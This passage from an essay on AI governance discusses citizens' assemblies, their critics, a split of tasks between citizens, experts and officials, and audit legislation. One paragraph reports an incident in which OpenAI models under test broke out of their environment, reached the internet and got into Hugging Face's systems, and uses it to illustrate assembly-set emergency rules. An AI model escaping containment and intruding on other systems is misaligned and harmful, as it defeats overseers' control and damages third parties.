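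The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think such proposals misunderstand democracy. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell writes that real democracy "involves actors struggling over power and resources", and that the most one can hope for is to moderate the struggle. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, he and Han recommend studying lasting publics instead of temporary panels chosen by lot. Because an assembly disbands, it cannot withhold votes, money or labour from a politician who ignores it, as unions, churches and parties can.

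In a related criticism, The Nation's review *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that Landemore's wider plan to replace elected politicians with citizens chosen by lot would make democracy undemocratic. The global assembly wouldn't replace a government, but people who thought it had chosen a reckless or timid pace couldn't vote its members out.

An assembly and a mass movement could help each other. ChinaTalk describes how public anger about data centres merged with fears about safety in the late summer of 2026, and campaigners marched for an AI treaty in four countries that November. Protests can frighten politicians, but protesters seldom agree on a detailed rule. An assembly could give the movement a rule that people with different politics had examined and accepted.

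### Dividing the work

Several of these objections apply to an assembly that tries to do everything. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving citizens only the tasks that suit them.

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk to accept | Citizens | Before an incident |
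| Set limits on what officials may do in an emergency | Citizens, with the authorities | Before an incident |
| Find out what has gone wrong | Experts | During it |
| Choose a response within the limits | Officials | During it |
| Judge whether institutions acted properly | Citizens | Afterwards |

Xiyue keeps citizens out of the diagnosis because diagnosis requires speed and specialist knowledge, and because sharing the details could be dangerous. Citizens can take their time over values and reviews.

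An incident from Amodei's essay shows how this could work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An assembly held the year before could have decided that any developer in this position must stop the test at once and warn the victim within a day. It could have let officials disconnect a data centre, but only after moving any hospital systems that ran there. During the incident, engineers would have read the logs to find out how the models escaped. Months later, the assembly could have asked whether OpenAI gave the warning on time and officials stayed within their powers.

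Values and diagnosis can't always be separated. Like the pathologists who disagreed about rat livers, engineers have to decide what to do with borderline evidence, such as a log that might show an attack or an ordinary fault. If citizens are willing to accept more false alarms, they could settle part of this beforehand by telling the experts to treat doubtful cases as dangerous.

Officials will also face emergencies that no assembly foresaw, so the limits need a default rule. For example, officials could be allowed to halt a system for up to 72 hours in such an emergency, but need approval from a court or legislature to extend the halt. A short halt is easy to reverse, though it could still harm people who depend on the system.

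Hindsight can also distort reviews, because people who know how a crisis ended tend to think the outcome was obvious all along. Reviewers should see the information that officials had at the time before they learn what happened next. No review can undo a catastrophe, so limits set beforehand matter much more for the worst dangers.

Someone would still have to enforce the limits. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US bill that would place outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories. Bogen, who runs an AI governance programme at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools. A legislature could provide one such tool by writing an assembly's limits into law, so that a failed test automatically stopped a release.

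That would be much easier to arrange in one country than worldwide, and it could still help with the stag hunt. A chief executive can quickly drop a pledge to slow down, but repealing a law takes longer and happens in public. If the United States passed a law requiring its companies to stop at a stated danger threshold, the Chinese government would have a better reason to expect them to stop, though it would still want inspectors to check.
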